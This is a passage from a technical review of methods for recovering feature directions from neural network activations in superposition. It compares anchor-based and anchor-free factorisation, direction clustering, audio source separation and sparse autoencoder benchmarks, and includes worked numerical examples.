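This result depends on the Dirichlet prior, just as the pure-sample estimates depend on features firing independently. The simulations took only their sizes from the benchmarks and drew the topics from the prior, so they don't show that topics in real newspaper articles have near-anchors.

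### Topics that share keywords

Chen, He and colleagues object that real topics are often correlated and share keywords, which violates separability. Politics and economics, for example, may often appear in the same documents, which affects X, or use the same words, which affects W. Arora and colleagues tested the effect of co-occurrence by making groups of topics occur together. The error increased with the correlation when data was limited, but with unlimited data it was the same as for uncorrelated topics. Shared vocabulary is worse because it can leave a topic without any anchor word, and more documents don't help.

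Huang, Fu and Sidiropoulos (2016), in *Anchor-Free Correlated Topic Modeling*, propose a method that doesn't need anchors. With unlimited data, the co-occurrence matrix is

Q = WRWᵀ,

where R records how strongly each pair of topics occurs together. Many choices of W and R give the same Q. The method picks the one for which the determinant of R has the smallest absolute value, while requiring W to be non-negative with columns that add up to one.

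When anchors exist, this works because no alternative topic matrix gives a smaller determinant of R. Any alternative has the form WA for some square matrix A, and the determinant of its R is the original one divided by (det A)². An anchor row of W has one non-zero entry, so the same row of WA is a multiple of one row of A. Since WA can't have negative entries, neither can A. Each column of A must also sum to one, so its length is at most 1, and the determinant of A is therefore at most 1 in absolute value. The determinant of R stays the same only if A merely reorders the topics.

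Huang and colleagues prove that the method also works under a weaker condition, which they call sufficiently scattered. With three topics, each word is a point in a triangle, placed according to how its use is divided among the topics. Anchor words are at the corners. The weaker condition roughly requires the words to surround the circle that just fits inside the triangle, so the corners can be empty.

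They compared the method with four anchor-based algorithms, including SPA and the practical algorithm of Arora and colleagues, on two collections of news articles with known categories. With five topics from the first collection, the method grouped 92% of articles correctly, compared with 62% to 64% for the others. With 25 topics, it grouped 74% correctly, compared with at most 47% for the others. With 25 topics from the second collection, it grouped 47% correctly, compared with at most 37% for the others, although one anchor-based algorithm found more coherent topics.

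In one of the five-topic runs, the practical anchor-word algorithm chose "predicts" and "slipping" as anchors for two topics that were both largely about the Lewinsky scandal, and it produced no topic for a school shooting in Arkansas. The anchor-free method produced one topic for each of the five stories.

Giving up anchors has a statistical disadvantage. Chen, He and colleagues analyse a different anchor-free method, and their error bound shrinks as documents get longer but not as the number of documents grows. With separability, algorithms can combine the words of all documents, and the error falls as the total number of words grows.

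The method of Huang and colleagues could also work where anchor neurons are missing in a layer without superposition, if the coefficients were non-negative. But the sufficiently scattered condition implies that the columns of W are linearly independent, so it can't hold when features outnumber neurons.

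## Finding more directions than dimensions

SPA stops after d picks because it subtracts signed combinations of them, and signed combinations of d linearly independent vectors can produce every point in d dimensions, leaving nothing more to subtract. But feature strengths are never negative, and non-negative combinations cover much less of the space. In the plane, for example, non-negative combinations of two vectors fill only the wedge between them. An algorithm that subtracts only non-negative combinations may therefore continue past d picks. Another approach looks for directions that many samples share instead of looking for corners.

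### Subtracting only non-negative combinations

Gillis's successive nonnegative projection algorithm (SNPA) differs from SPA only in how it computes residuals. After each pick, it finds, for each sample, the nearest weighted sum of the picks so far, using non-negative weights that add up to at most one. The sample minus this sum is its new residual.

These sums fill the convex hull of the picks and the origin. A corner of the data that SNPA hasn't picked yet lies outside this hull, so it still has a nonzero residual, however many points SNPA has already picked.

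The ideal pentagon data has one full-strength pure sample per feature and no mixtures. If SNPA picks feature 1 first, features 3 and 4 have the longest residuals, at 1, because subtracting a positive multiple of w_1 cannot shorten them. After it picks feature 3, features 4 and 5 both have residuals of 0.95, and the last two picks each have a residual of 0.69. SNPA finds all five features, while SPA stops at two.

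This works for the pentagon, whose cone is the whole plane, only because no sample has a total strength above one. If features 1 and 2 also fired together at full strength, their sum would have length 1.62 and SNPA would pick it first. Dividing each sample by p·h, as for the flat slice, would restore the limit on total strength, but only if the cone is pointed. SNPA therefore needs a pointed cone whenever total strengths vary freely.

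The XRAY algorithm of Kumar and colleagues includes this division and works with cones throughout:

1. Choose a sample outside the cone of the rays selected so far, and call its residual r. At the start, r is the sample itself.
2. Give every sample h the score (r·h)/(p·h), and select the ray of the sample with the highest score.
3. Find the nearest point of the enlarged cone to each sample, and take the difference as the new residual.
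4. Repeat until every sample lies in the cone.

The residual r has a positive inner product with the sample it came from but not with any ray already selected, so the highest-scoring sample always lies on a new ray. Dividing by p·h turns each mixture into a weighted average of features, so its score is a weighted average of their scores and can't exceed the highest of them.

For example, suppose the pentagon has the third coordinate that records total strength, and p = (0, 0, 1). Suppose also that the longest activation contains feature 1 at full strength and feature 2 at half strength. With this activation as r, feature 1 scores 2.65, the mixture scores 2.54, and feature 2 scores 2.31. XRAY selects feature 1, while SPA would have selected the mixture. If both features are at full strength, the two features and their mixture all score 3.31, and XRAY needs an extra step to resolve the tie.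 Gillis regards such ties as a weakness of the algorithm.

XRAY can return more than d directions if the cone is pointed and has more than d extreme rays, which is possible in three or more dimensions. If the cone is not pointed, no suitable p exists, and the projection fails too. For example, features 1, 3 and 4 of the pentagon surround the origin, so their cone is the whole plane. Once an algorithm has selected these three, all residuals are zero, even though it has not found features 2 and 5.

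Gillis tested the three algorithms on 20 endmembers in 10 dimensions. SPA never found more than 10. With random mixtures and Gaussian noise, SNPA found all 20 at standard deviations up to 0.017, and XRAY at standard deviations up to 0.0076. When the mixtures were midpoints pushed outwards, the limits were 0.023 for SNPA and 0.001 for XRAY. All the endmembers had non-negative entries, so every cone was pointed, but the cones of activations may not be.

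Finding the extra directions also takes more computing time, because SNPA and XRAY solve a small optimization problem for every sample after each pick. On an image with 94,249 pixels and eight endmembers, SPA took less than half a second, XRAY about half a minute and SNPA about a minute.

### Features inside the cone

Even in a pointed cone, some features may lie between others, where neither algorithm can tell them from mixtures. *Sparse Separable Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Nadisic, Vandaele and colleagues, 2020) shows that sparsity can reveal them. Suppose no sample contains more than k features. A feature inside a triangle of three others is a combination of all three, but usually not of any two. If k = 2, it can't be a mixture of the three corners, so it must be a separate component.

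The algorithm first runs SNPA to find the corners. It then repeatedly picks the sample with the largest error when approximated by a combination of at most k earlier picks. Some of these later picks are mixtures, so the algorithm finally discards every pick that is a combination of at most k others. Without noise, this finds all directions if none of them is a non-negative combination of k other samples.

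The search takes a lot of computation because it has to check every set of k picks. With 1,000 picks and k = 3, there are 166 million sets. Also, when mixtures are random, the guarantee holds only if k is smaller than the number of dimensions the data span. In the plane, k can therefore only be 1, which means every sample is pure and the task is to list the rays.

### Clustering directions

Mixtures needn't be absent for such a list to be useful, as long as they are more spread out than the pure samples. One can then find the features by clustering:

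1. Subtract the offset, and drop activations that are too short to distinguish from noise.
2. Divide every remaining activation by its length.
3. Find the sample with the most others within a chosen angle, the cluster width. Make these samples a cluster and set them aside.
4. Repeat step 3 until the largest remaining cluster is below a chosen minimum size, and discard the rest.
5. Average the samples in each cluster and rescale the result to length 1.

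The method doesn't require linear independence or a pointed cone, so the number of clusters can exceed d. It does require removing the offset in step 1. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that transformer activations bunch around a dominant mean direction in every model and layer it examined. Without step 1, most activations would fall in a small patch of the sphere, whichever features they contained.

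K-means, the best-known clustering method, has no equivalent of step 4. It assigns every sample to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, so mixtures pull the centres away from the features. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) applies K-means to a model's activations and measures how often each centre is nearest. That frequency includes mixtures, so it doesn't measure how often a feature occurs alone.

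### Several speakers and two microphones

Clustering directions is an established technique in blind source separation, which recovers individual sounds from recordings of their mixture. Two microphones record h = Wx, where x_i is the sound of speaker i and w_i describes how strongly each microphone picks it up. With more than two speakers, there are more directions w_i than dimensions in h, as in superposition. When only one person is speaking, h points along that person's w_i.

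Researchers usually split the recording by both time and pitch, because two people who talk at once often differ in which pitches dominate. The DUET method assumes that a single speaker dominates at most of the resulting points. TIFROM requires only one small region per speaker where that speaker is alone, which is the separability assumption again. *A Generalised Directional Laplacian Distribution* (2017) describes the general task as clustering directions on half a sphere. Half is enough because a sound wave swings between positive and negative values, so w_i and −w_i represent the same speaker. Feature strengths have only one sign, so clustering activations on half a sphere would merge every pair of features that point in opposite directions.

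Arberet, Gribonval and Bimbot, in *A Robust Method to Count and Locate Audio Sources*, describe a method called DEMIX, which tests for a single speaker before it clusters. It takes about ten neighbouring points in time or pitch and finds the line along which they vary most. It then computes

T = variance along that line / average variance in the other directions.

If one speaker dominates, the points lie close to a line and T is large. In two regions that the paper shows, T is about 3 with several active speakers and about 100,000 with essentially one. T also indicates how far to trust the direction. For m points, its variance is roughly

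T / ((m − 1)(T − 1)²).

With ten points, this gives a typical error of 1.9° at T = 100 and 17° at T = 3.

DEMIX starts a cluster from the region with the highest T and adds every region whose direction matches that region's within their combined errors. It repeats this with the remaining regions, then averages the directions in each cluster, giving more weight to reliable regions, and removes clusters that could be copies of others. It doesn't require the number of speakers as an input.

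Arberet and colleagues tested DEMIX on noiseless two-channel mixtures of English speech, with evenly spaced directions and ten mixtures for each number of speakers. DEMIX found the correct number of speakers in every mixture of two to seven, 70% of the mixtures of eight, 20% of those of nine and none of those of ten. When they moved the directions of three speakers closer together, its error stayed below a thousandth of the gap between directions until the gap was about 0.001°. Variants of K-means had errors almost as large as the gap, even though they were given the number of speakers and Arberet and colleagues counted only the best of ten runs.

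DEMIX depends on the fact that sound persists, so neighbouring points often contain the same speaker at different strengths. If those points align, the speaker is alone. Activations from separate inputs to a network have no such neighbours, although a feature might sometimes remain the only active one over several consecutive words. Otherwise, the evidence that a sample is pure has to come from unrelated samples that point in the same direction.

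### The pentagon at p = 0.3

The pentagon shows how strong this evidence can be. At p = 0.3, the pure share is 43.3%, so each of the five feature directions holds 8.7% of the non-zero samples. The remaining 56.7% are mixtures. If they were spread evenly around the circle, the share within 1° of a given direction would be

56.7% × 2/360 = 0.3%.

The pure samples outnumber these mixtures by more than 25 to one.

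The mixtures are spread almost evenly. When pairs of features have strengths uniform between 0 and 1, 0.22% of the non-zero samples fall within 1° of each feature direction, compared with 0.21% for an even spread. Some of these samples are nearly pure, and others come from the feature's two neighbours firing at almost equal strength.

About 8,320 of the 10,000 inputs are non-zero. Each feature direction has about 720 samples exactly on it and about 26 mixtures close to it. All five features stand out clearly, although none of the pure samples is a corner of the hull.

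### Noise, cluster width and minimum size

If we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to both coordinates, the direction of a pure sample of strength x is off by about σ/x radians, so weak samples scatter the most. With σ = 0.02, the typical error is 1.1° at full strength and 11° at a strength of 0.1. The table shows the approximate share of non-zero samples that are pure and still lie close to a given feature's direction.

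| Noise σ | Within 1° | Within 5° |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 8.7% |
| 0.01 | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| 0.02 | 2.8% | 7.1% |
| 0.05 | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 2.8% |
| Evenly spread mixtures, for comparison | 0.3% | 1.6% |

At σ = 0.05, widening the cluster from 1° to 5° collects four times as many pure samples but five times as many mixtures. The better width depends on the size of the dataset. With 10,000 inputs, a 1° cluster around a feature contains about 99 pure samples and 26 mixtures. A 1° cluster elsewhere would contain about 26 mixtures, give or take 5, so a minimum size of 60 separates the two cases well. With 200 inputs, a 1° cluster around a feature has two pure samples, which could easily be chance. A 5° cluster has about eight pure samples and three mixtures, which is enough to notice.

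Noise also gives empty inputs a direction. They make up 17% of all inputs here, and dividing them by their length would scatter them around the circle. At σ = 0.05, dropping activations shorter than 0.2 removes nearly all of them. It also removes about a fifth of the pure samples, but the removed samples are the ones with the least reliable directions.

The same trade-off exists in audio. In the 2006 conference version of their paper, Arberet and colleagues note that heavy smoothing of the data merges close directions, while light smoothing produces spurious peaks. *Extraction of Uncorrelated Sparse Sources from Signal Mixtures using a Clustering Method* (Woolfson, 2018) describes another method that looks for stretches with a single source. It outperformed three others on clean signals with well-chosen settings, but it was very sensitive to those settings and could be more sensitive to noise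 than two of the others.

Feature directions are harder to find when there are more features than the pentagon's five. With 20 evenly spaced features and p still at 0.3, pure samples of each feature make up only 0.03% of the non-zero samples, while mixtures within 1° of its direction make up 0.55%. If p is lowered to keep the mean active count at 1.5, the pure share rises to 2.2% per feature. With 100 features and the same mean active count, it is 0.4%, barely more than the 0.3% from mixtures. Neighbouring features are then only 3.6° apart, so a 5° cluster contains three of them.

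Higher dimensions have much more room for separate directions. In 100 dimensions, fewer than one in 10³⁰ evenly spread directions would fall within 30° of a given one. But noise also adds up across dimensions. With σ = 0.05 in each of 100 coordinates, the noise has a length of about 0.5 and tilts a full-strength pure sample by 27°. A 1° cluster would therefore be empty, and the width needs to be about 30°. It can't be much larger, because an equal mixture of two perpendicular features is only 45° from each.

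The main competitors in high dimensions are mixtures of the same few features. If features fire independently, the number of pure samples of a feature, divided by the number of samples that contain exactly one given pair, is

p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ / (p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻²) = (1 − p)/p.

The ratio of pure samples per feature to samples per pair is 2.3 at p = 0.3 and 99 at p = 0.01, whatever the number of features. With 100 features at p = 0.01, a dataset of 100,000 inputs has about 370 pure samples per feature and fewer than four samples per pair. Any minimum cluster size between about 20 and 200 would work if the cluster is wide enough to contain most of the pure samples. With only 2,060 inputs, which is enough to see every feature alone, a minimum cluster size of five would discard about one feature in eight.

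### False clusters and merged features

Mixtures spread out only if the strengths of their features vary independently. If every feature in the pentagon is either off or at full strength, each combination always produces the same activation. The combination of all five cancels to zero, and the other activations fall on ten directions. Each of the five feature directions holds 14% of the non-zero samples, some of which are mixtures. The other five directions lie halfway between neighbouring features and hold 6% each. Within each of these ten clusters, all samples point in exactly the same direction, so only cluster size distinguishes the feature directions from the others.

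Related features can cause the same problem if they tend to fire in a fixed ratio. Suppose feature A is always twice as strong as feature B when they fire together. Their joint samples then lie on the ray of 2w_A + w_B and form as tight a cluster as the samples of a single feature would. If A and B never occur apart, one can't tell the pair from a single feature using the activations. If each also occurs alone, there are three clusters, and one can check whether any centre is a non-negative combination of two others, as Nadisic and colleagues do with their picks. In 100 dimensions, a true feature would be such a combination only by coincidence, but in the pentagon every true feature is one, because each lies between its two neighbours.

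With a wide cluster, the joint samples may not appear separately. If w_A and w_B are perpendicular and equally long, the ray of 2w_A + w_B is 27° from w_A, so a 30° cluster around A includes it. If a quarter of the samples in that cluster are joint ones, they tilt its average 6.6° toward w_B. More data doesn't reduce this error, since the joint samples all shift the average in the same direction.

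Features that are nearly parallel merge in a similar way. Two equally common features 4° apart produce a single 5° cluster whose average is 2° from both. If one is much more common, the average lies close to it and the rare feature is missed. Noise limits how much a narrower width can help. Two equal bell-shaped clusters have separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the plane with σ = 0.05, the features must therefore be at least 5.7° apart, even for full-strength samples.

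Sparse autoencoders have a related ambiguity. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) describes feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small autoencoder becomes several finer ones in a larger one. If a network stores these finer features in nearly parallel directions, a wide cluster would return the broad feature, and narrow clusters would return the finer ones, provided each finer feature has enough pure samples to reach the minimum cluster size.

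## Measuring how recovery falls as features fire together

Clustering finds all five directions of the pentagon when an average of 1.5 features are active, but it must fail at some higher average because pure samples become too rare. One can find where a given method fails by running it on synthetic data with known directions and raising λ step by step while holding everything else fixed.

### A test with known directions

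The test uses the same n unit directions in d dimensions throughout, chosen at random or by training the toy model once. Each value of λ has its own dataset of N samples, in which each feature is active independently with probability p = λ/n. The distribution of strengths and the noise are the same for every dataset. The method is run on each dataset, and the sweep is repeated with several random seeds.

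Training a new toy model at each sparsity would change the directions along with λ. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, did this with 40 features in 20 dimensions to study their geometry. The share of features that Bal's measure classed as having a dimension to themselves fell from 100% at S = 0 to 26% at S = 0.3 and 2% at S = 0.6. If recovery changed during such a sweep, it would be unclear whether the mixtures or the new geometry caused it. Too little training can also mislead. With 20 features in 20 dimensions, no directions need to overlap, yet about 82% of the features seemed to be in superposition at S = 0.99 after 1,500 training steps. None were in superposition after 8,000 steps. Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to settle.

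With N fixed, λ also determines how often each feature appears, so it helps to calculate the number of pure samples in advance. The table lists these numbers for 100 features and 10,000 samples. The last column gives the expected share of features that appear alone at least five times. A clustering method with a minimum cluster size of five could find at most this share from pure samples.

| λ | Samples with a given feature | Samples with that feature alone | Features alone at least five times |
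|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | 95% |
| 1 | 100 | 37 | 100% |
| 3 | 300 | 15 | 99.9% |
| 4 | 400 | 7 | 83% |
| 5 | 500 | 3.1 | 20% |
| 6 | 600 | 1.3 | 1% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 0% |

Recovery should therefore stay near 100% up to λ = 3 and collapse by λ = 6. A sweep that jumped from λ = 1 to λ = 10 would show that recovery fails but not where. Even ten times as many samples would raise the λ at which recovery collapses by only two or three. A method that still works far above that point must be getting its information from mixtures.

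### Scoring the estimates

We can score a method by computing the cosine similarity between every estimate and every true direction, and then finding the one-to-one matching with the most pairs above a chosen threshold. Three numbers describe the result: the share of true features without a match, the share of estimates without a match, and the typical angle between matched directions. For example, if a method returns 120 estimates for 100 features and 80 of them match, it misses 20% of the features, and 33% of its estimates are false.

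Looser scores can hide some of these errors. Korznikov and colleagues score each feature by its nearest estimate, so surplus estimates don't lower the score and a single estimate can count as the match for two features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso match estimates to features one to one, but average the similarity over all matched pairs. If half the estimates are exact and the other half have a similarity of 0.4, the average is 0.7, about the same as if every estimate were 45° off. They also divide by the number of estimates when there are fewer estimates than features. With 4,096 estimates for 16,384 features, as they recommend, a method could get a perfect score while missing three quarters of the features.

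The threshold must also be chosen carefully. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) requires a similarity of 0.95, or an angle of at most 18°. An estimate that passes can still contain a third as much of a perpendicular feature as of the main one. At 0.8, which Korznikov and colleagues use in 100 dimensions, it can contain three quarters as much. In the pentagon, a threshold of 0.8 would accept all five false directions halfway between neighbouring features, since each is 36° from a true one. Even at 0.95, a random direction in the plane would match one of the five features half the time. One should therefore also score an equal number of random directions for comparison.

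The similarity should keep its sign. Taking the absolute value, as Bal and SynthSAEBench do, means that an estimate of one member of an antipodal pair also counts as an estimate of the other.

The three scores help identify what went wrong. If a method misses mainly rare features, it probably needs more data. If it misses common and rare features alike once λ passes a certain value, pure samples have probably run out. A false estimate near the sum of two true directions is a mixture, while one close to a direction that already has a match is a duplicate. Angular error from noise shrinks as the dataset grows, but a tilt caused by features that often fire together does not.

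An accurate count of features does not show that the recovered directions are correct. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) trained 100 toy models with 20 features in 5 dimensions and S between 0.001 and 0.999, so λ ranged from about 20 down to 0.02. They estimated the effective number of features as the exponential of the entropy of the features' shares of total activation. The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the models' weights. But five equally active false directions in the pentagon would also give an effective number of exactly five.

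### How a sparse autoencoder estimates directions

Most recent tests of this kind use sparse autoencoders. Such a network has m units called latents, each with its own direction v_j. In the version that Cui and colleagues analyse, the encoder projects the activation onto each direction and removes negative values:

z_j = ReLU(v_j·h).

The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = z_1 v_1 + … + z_m v_m.

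Training adjusts the directions to minimize the average squared distance between h and ĥ. The trained v_j are estimates of the feature directions, and the z_j are estimates of their strengths. Many versions also have offsets and separate encoder directions. They keep the number of active latents low by either penalizing the sum of the z_j or, in the TopK version, keeping only the k largest.

An encoder with exactly the right feature directions can still return the wrong strengths when features fire together. In the first of two examples from Cui and colleagues, feature 1 has a dimension to itself, while features 2 and 3 are an antipodal pair. If the true strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8), the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the encoder returns (0.5, 0.2, 0). Feature 2, the strongest, now looks weaker than feature 1, which Cui and colleagues call feature shrinking. The decoder still rebuilds the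 activation perfectly, so the reconstruction error is zero even though the strengths are wrong. As with any antipodal pair, no method could recover the lost strength from the activation alone.

Their other example, feature vanishing, uses the triangle with strengths (0.7, 0.5, 0.3). The encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0), so two of the three active features disappear. Part of this loss is avoidable, because strengths of (0.4, 0.2, 0) would rebuild the activation exactly, but a single projection followed by ReLU doesn't find them. A test of directions alone would show no error in either example, so errors in the strengths need a separate score.

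### What the theorem for extreme sparsity covers

Cui and colleagues prove that, as S approaches 1, the true directions minimize the reconstruction loss if the network has at least n latents and no two features have a positive inner product. Only pure samples matter for the loss in this limit. If each v_i equals w_i and has length 1, then for a pure sample x_i w_i, latent i returns x_i, and every other latent j returns ReLU(x_i w_j·w_i), which is zero because the inner product isn't positive. The decoder therefore returns x_i w_i exactly, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

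They also state that when the network has exactly n latents, this solution is unique up to their order. Two perpendicular antipodal pairs of features are a counterexample. If we rotate all four latents by 45°, each one lies halfway between two features, but the network still rebuilds every vector in the plane perfectly. More generally, 2d latents arranged as d perpendicular antipodal pairs can rebuild any activation, whatever the features are. The two solutions differ only in sparsity, since the true directions use one latent for each pure sample and the rotated ones use two. A sparsity penalty would favour the true directions, but the loss in the theorem doesn't include one.

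The condition on inner products is also restrictive, because at most 2d non-zero vectors in d dimensions can satisfy it. To see why, pick one vector w and remove from all the others the part that points along w. For two vectors u and v, the new inner product is

u·v − (u·w)(v·w)/‖w‖².

Since u·w and v·w are both zero or negative, their product is zero or positive, so the new inner product is still zero or negative. This step removes one dimension and at most two vectors: w and possibly one that points the opposite way. After d steps, no dimensions remain, so there were at most 2d vectors.

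The theorem can therefore cover at most two features per dimension. The triangle and the antipodal pair meet this limit, but the pentagon exceeds it. If the latents match the pentagon's five directions, a full-strength pure sample of feature 1 also activates its two neighbours at 0.31, and the decoder returns 1.19 w_1. Shortening all five latents by about 8% corrects this for pure samples. But two perpendicular antipodal pairs, with the fifth latent unused, reconstruct both pure samples and mixtures, so this arrangement has a lower loss if any features fire together.

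Cui and colleagues note that a TopK rule can allow recovery despite positive inner products. For example, when k = 1 and all directions have length 1, a pure sample has its largest projection on its own feature, so keeping only that latent rebuilds the sample exactly, however many features there are. The theorem's intuition that pure samples reveal the directions can therefore hold even when its condition fails, provided the network enforces sparsity.

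### The test with 200 features

For their synthetic test, Cui and colleagues used the toy model to compress 200 features into 20 dimensions, then trained a sparse autoencoder with 200 latents on the activations. In 20 dimensions, at most 40 directions can have pairwise inner products that are all zero or negative, so the test doesn't meet the theorem's condition at any sparsity.

They varied S, but the average number of active features, λ = 200(1 − S), is easier to interpret. At S = 0.9, an average of 20 features are active, as many as there are dimensions, and fewer than 2 samples in 100 million are pure. The average doesn't fall to 1 until S = 0.995. On a plot with S running from 0 to 1, pure samples are common only within the last 2% of the axis.

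The score was the average number of true features that activate each latent. They passed each feature of each sample through the encoder separately. For each latent, they then added up its responses to each feature over all samples and counted the feature if the total exceeded a threshold. The average fell as S rose, which they take as support for the theory.

This is weaker evidence than a matching test would give. Two hundred latents that all responded to the same feature would score as well as 200 that each responded to a different one. The total also depends on how often a feature occurs, and features occur 50 times less often at S = 0.99 than at S = 0.5. With a fixed threshold, the score can improve as S rises even if the network stays the same.

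In the same experiments, Cui and colleagues also trained a version that gives more weight to errors in dimensions with higher variance. When the features were less sparse, this version recovered their true strengths better than the standard one, although both rebuilt the activations about equally well.

### Good reconstruction with wrong directions

Bal's experiments show how far reconstruction and recovery can diverge. The toy model had 32 features in 8 dimensions at S = 0.95, so λ was 1.6. It represented 22 of the features well and dropped the rest. Bal trained TopK autoencoders with 128 latents on the toy model's activations and counted a feature as found if its absolute similarity to some latent was at least 0.9.

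| Latents kept per sample (k) | Reconstruction loss | Represented features found |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |

The network with the lowest loss found the fewest features, and the network that found them all had a loss 34 times as high. With 13 latents available for each sample, a network can rebuild any point in 8 dimensions from many different sets of directions. At this threshold, 128 random directions would match about 11% of the features, so the network with the lowest loss did no better than chance.

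Allowing too few latents can also give wrong directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that autoencoders then mix correlated features, even if the true directions are perpendicular.

Bal also checked whether the matching latents fired when their features were present. In a well-trained autoencoder, 2 of the 22 matched features had a latent that never did. Bal traces such cases to antipodal pairs, whose two directions get the same score when the similarity measure ignores sign.

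At λ = 20, the three autoencoders that failed on Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency data explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, although one of them matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features with a similarity of at least 0.8. With unequal frequencies, all four types explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK autoencoder recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent.

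Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found an even clearer conflict between explaining variance and learning accurate directions in matching pursuit autoencoders. These choose latents one at a time and, like SPA, remove the part of the activation that each choice explains before making the next. With fewer dimensions, the same features overlapped more, and the autoencoders explained more of the variance but their directions became less accurate. A more flexible encoder can use the overlaps between directions in more ways to fit an activation.

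### Pure samples that autoencoders did not use

Plascencia used 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions and strengths drawn uniformly between 1 and 2. When the features were independent, each fired with probability 1/32, so λ was 8. Plascencia then turned a growing share of the features into "children" that could fire only with a "parent". When every feature belonged to a parent-child pair, λ was 4.1. As Plascencia points out, the sweep therefore changed both the number of active features and their dependence on one another.

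None of the 200 autoencoders in the main experiment found all the features, and none contained a latent that met Plascencia's definition of a mixture of two features. In every setting, they found at most 3.6% of the features on average. Another 3,300 runs with a faster training method covered the full range of settings and raised this maximum only to 4.6%. Reconstruction was nearly perfect throughout, with a loss at most about 0.1% of that of a network that always returns zero. Most true features had no latent close to them, and the share of latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the true share of active features. With independent features, for example, about 123 of 256 latents were active per sample instead of 8.

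The data did contain pure samples. With independent features and 262,144 training samples, each feature appears alone about 2.5 times on average. There was no noise, and the strengths varied continuously, so two samples point in exactly the same direction only if both are pure samples of the same feature. A search for such pairs should find every feature that appears alone at least twice, which is about 71% of them. These autoencoders therefore failed on data from which a simple pure-sample method could recover most of the directions. But the search would fail with even modest noise, and it could never find a feature that fires only with its parent.

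Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied co-activation by scaling down all firing probabilities in their benchmark. The ranking of the autoencoder types stayed broadly the same. Halving the probabilities reduces the average number of active features from 34 to about 17. If features fired independently, fewer than one sample in a million would be pure even then, so co-activation is still too high for pure samples to help.

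### Reading features when the directions are known

Identifying which features are active is a different task if one already knows their directions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study it with the toy model's decoder, ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Each feature is either 0 or 1, and the decoder succeeds if its output is positive for exactly the active features. For directions of length 1, the projection onto w_i is

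x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (w_i·w_j) x_j.

The offset b_i subtracts ½ plus the average of the interference sum. The decoder is then right about feature i as long as the interference stays within ½ of its average.

If the directions are spread evenly over the d dimensions, the squared inner products of w_i with all n directions add up to n/d. The variance of the interference is then at most pn/d, or λ/d. Ignoring a correction for the largest single overlap, the probability that the interference strays by more than ½ is at most 2e^(−d/(8λ)). For the decoder to be right about all n features at once, except with probability ε, it is enough that

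λ ≤ d / (8 ln(2n/ε)).

The full theorem subtracts dμ/6 from the right-hand side, where μ is the largest absolute inner product between two directions. When μ is small enough, the decoder works for typical inputs with up to order d/log n active features.

This limit assumes that positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel. In the worst case, all the active features interfere in the same direction. Each overlap is around 1/√d, so the interference from k features can reach about k/√d, and the decoder is reliable for every possible input only up to order √d active features. For n > d + 1 directions whose pairwise inner products all have the same absolute value, Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that the exact limit is about half of √(d(n − 1)/(n − d)). For random directions, their guarantee is lower by a factor of order √(log n).

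In two dimensions, features can be read reliably only when very few are active together. In the pentagon, feature 1 has a projection of 0.62 when it is absent and its two neighbours are active, but only 0.19 when it is present together with feature 3. No offset can reject the first case and accept the second, so the decoder is reliable only when a single feature is active. In the triangle, it is reliable with up to two active features.

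The results are different in high dimensions. The table compares the limits for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions, with ε = 0.05 and the smallest overlaps possible for that many directions.

| Task | General limit | Limit in this example |
|---|---|---|
| See every feature alone | λ up to about ln(Np / ln n) | about 9 with a billion samples |
| Read the active features of typical inputs | λ of order d/log n | at least 66 |
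| Read the active features of every possible input | order √d active features | 53 |

The two limits for reading are close here because the theorem for typical inputs has a conservative constant. With 100 times as many features and dimensions, these limits are about 6,150 and 527. With the same billion samples, the limit for seeing every feature alone falls to about 3, because each feature is much rarer at the same λ.

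Features can therefore be sparse enough to decode but far too dense to supply pure samples. With 50 features active on average, the decoder in the example would still identify every active feature on at least 95% of inputs, but seeing each of the 100,000 features alone would take about 10²⁶ samples.

Features are harder to read when their strengths vary. With strengths uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and λ = 66, the interference has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Detecting weak features would require a threshold of 0.1, which would also let through about 1,700 absent features per input.

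Conditions are less tidy in SynthSAEBench, where features vary in strength and an average of 34 are active at once in 768 dimensions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a classifier for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, using labels for when the feature was active. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of occurrences that the classifier detects. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) matches each latent to the feature it correlates with best, then uses the same score as its standard for judging other measures of autoencoder quality. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.97, while the best type of autoencoder, which had no labels, reached about 0.88. The activations thus contain enough information to detect common features accurately even when so many features are active together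 that pure samples are practically absent, but the classifiers needed labels to extract it.

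## Recovering directions without pure samples

Pure samples are sufficient for finding directions but not necessary, because mixtures also limit where the directions can lie. For example, points along the sides of a triangle can be enough to reconstruct it, even if none sits at a corner. Several methods have proven guarantees for data made up entirely of mixtures, and each replaces purity with a different assumption.

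### The smallest simplex around the data

In the 1990s, Craig proposed finding the smallest-volume simplex that contains every pixel and taking its corners as the endmembers. These corners can lie where there are no data, so the method can return an endmember that has no pure pixel, unlike N-FINDR, which picks its corners from the pixels.

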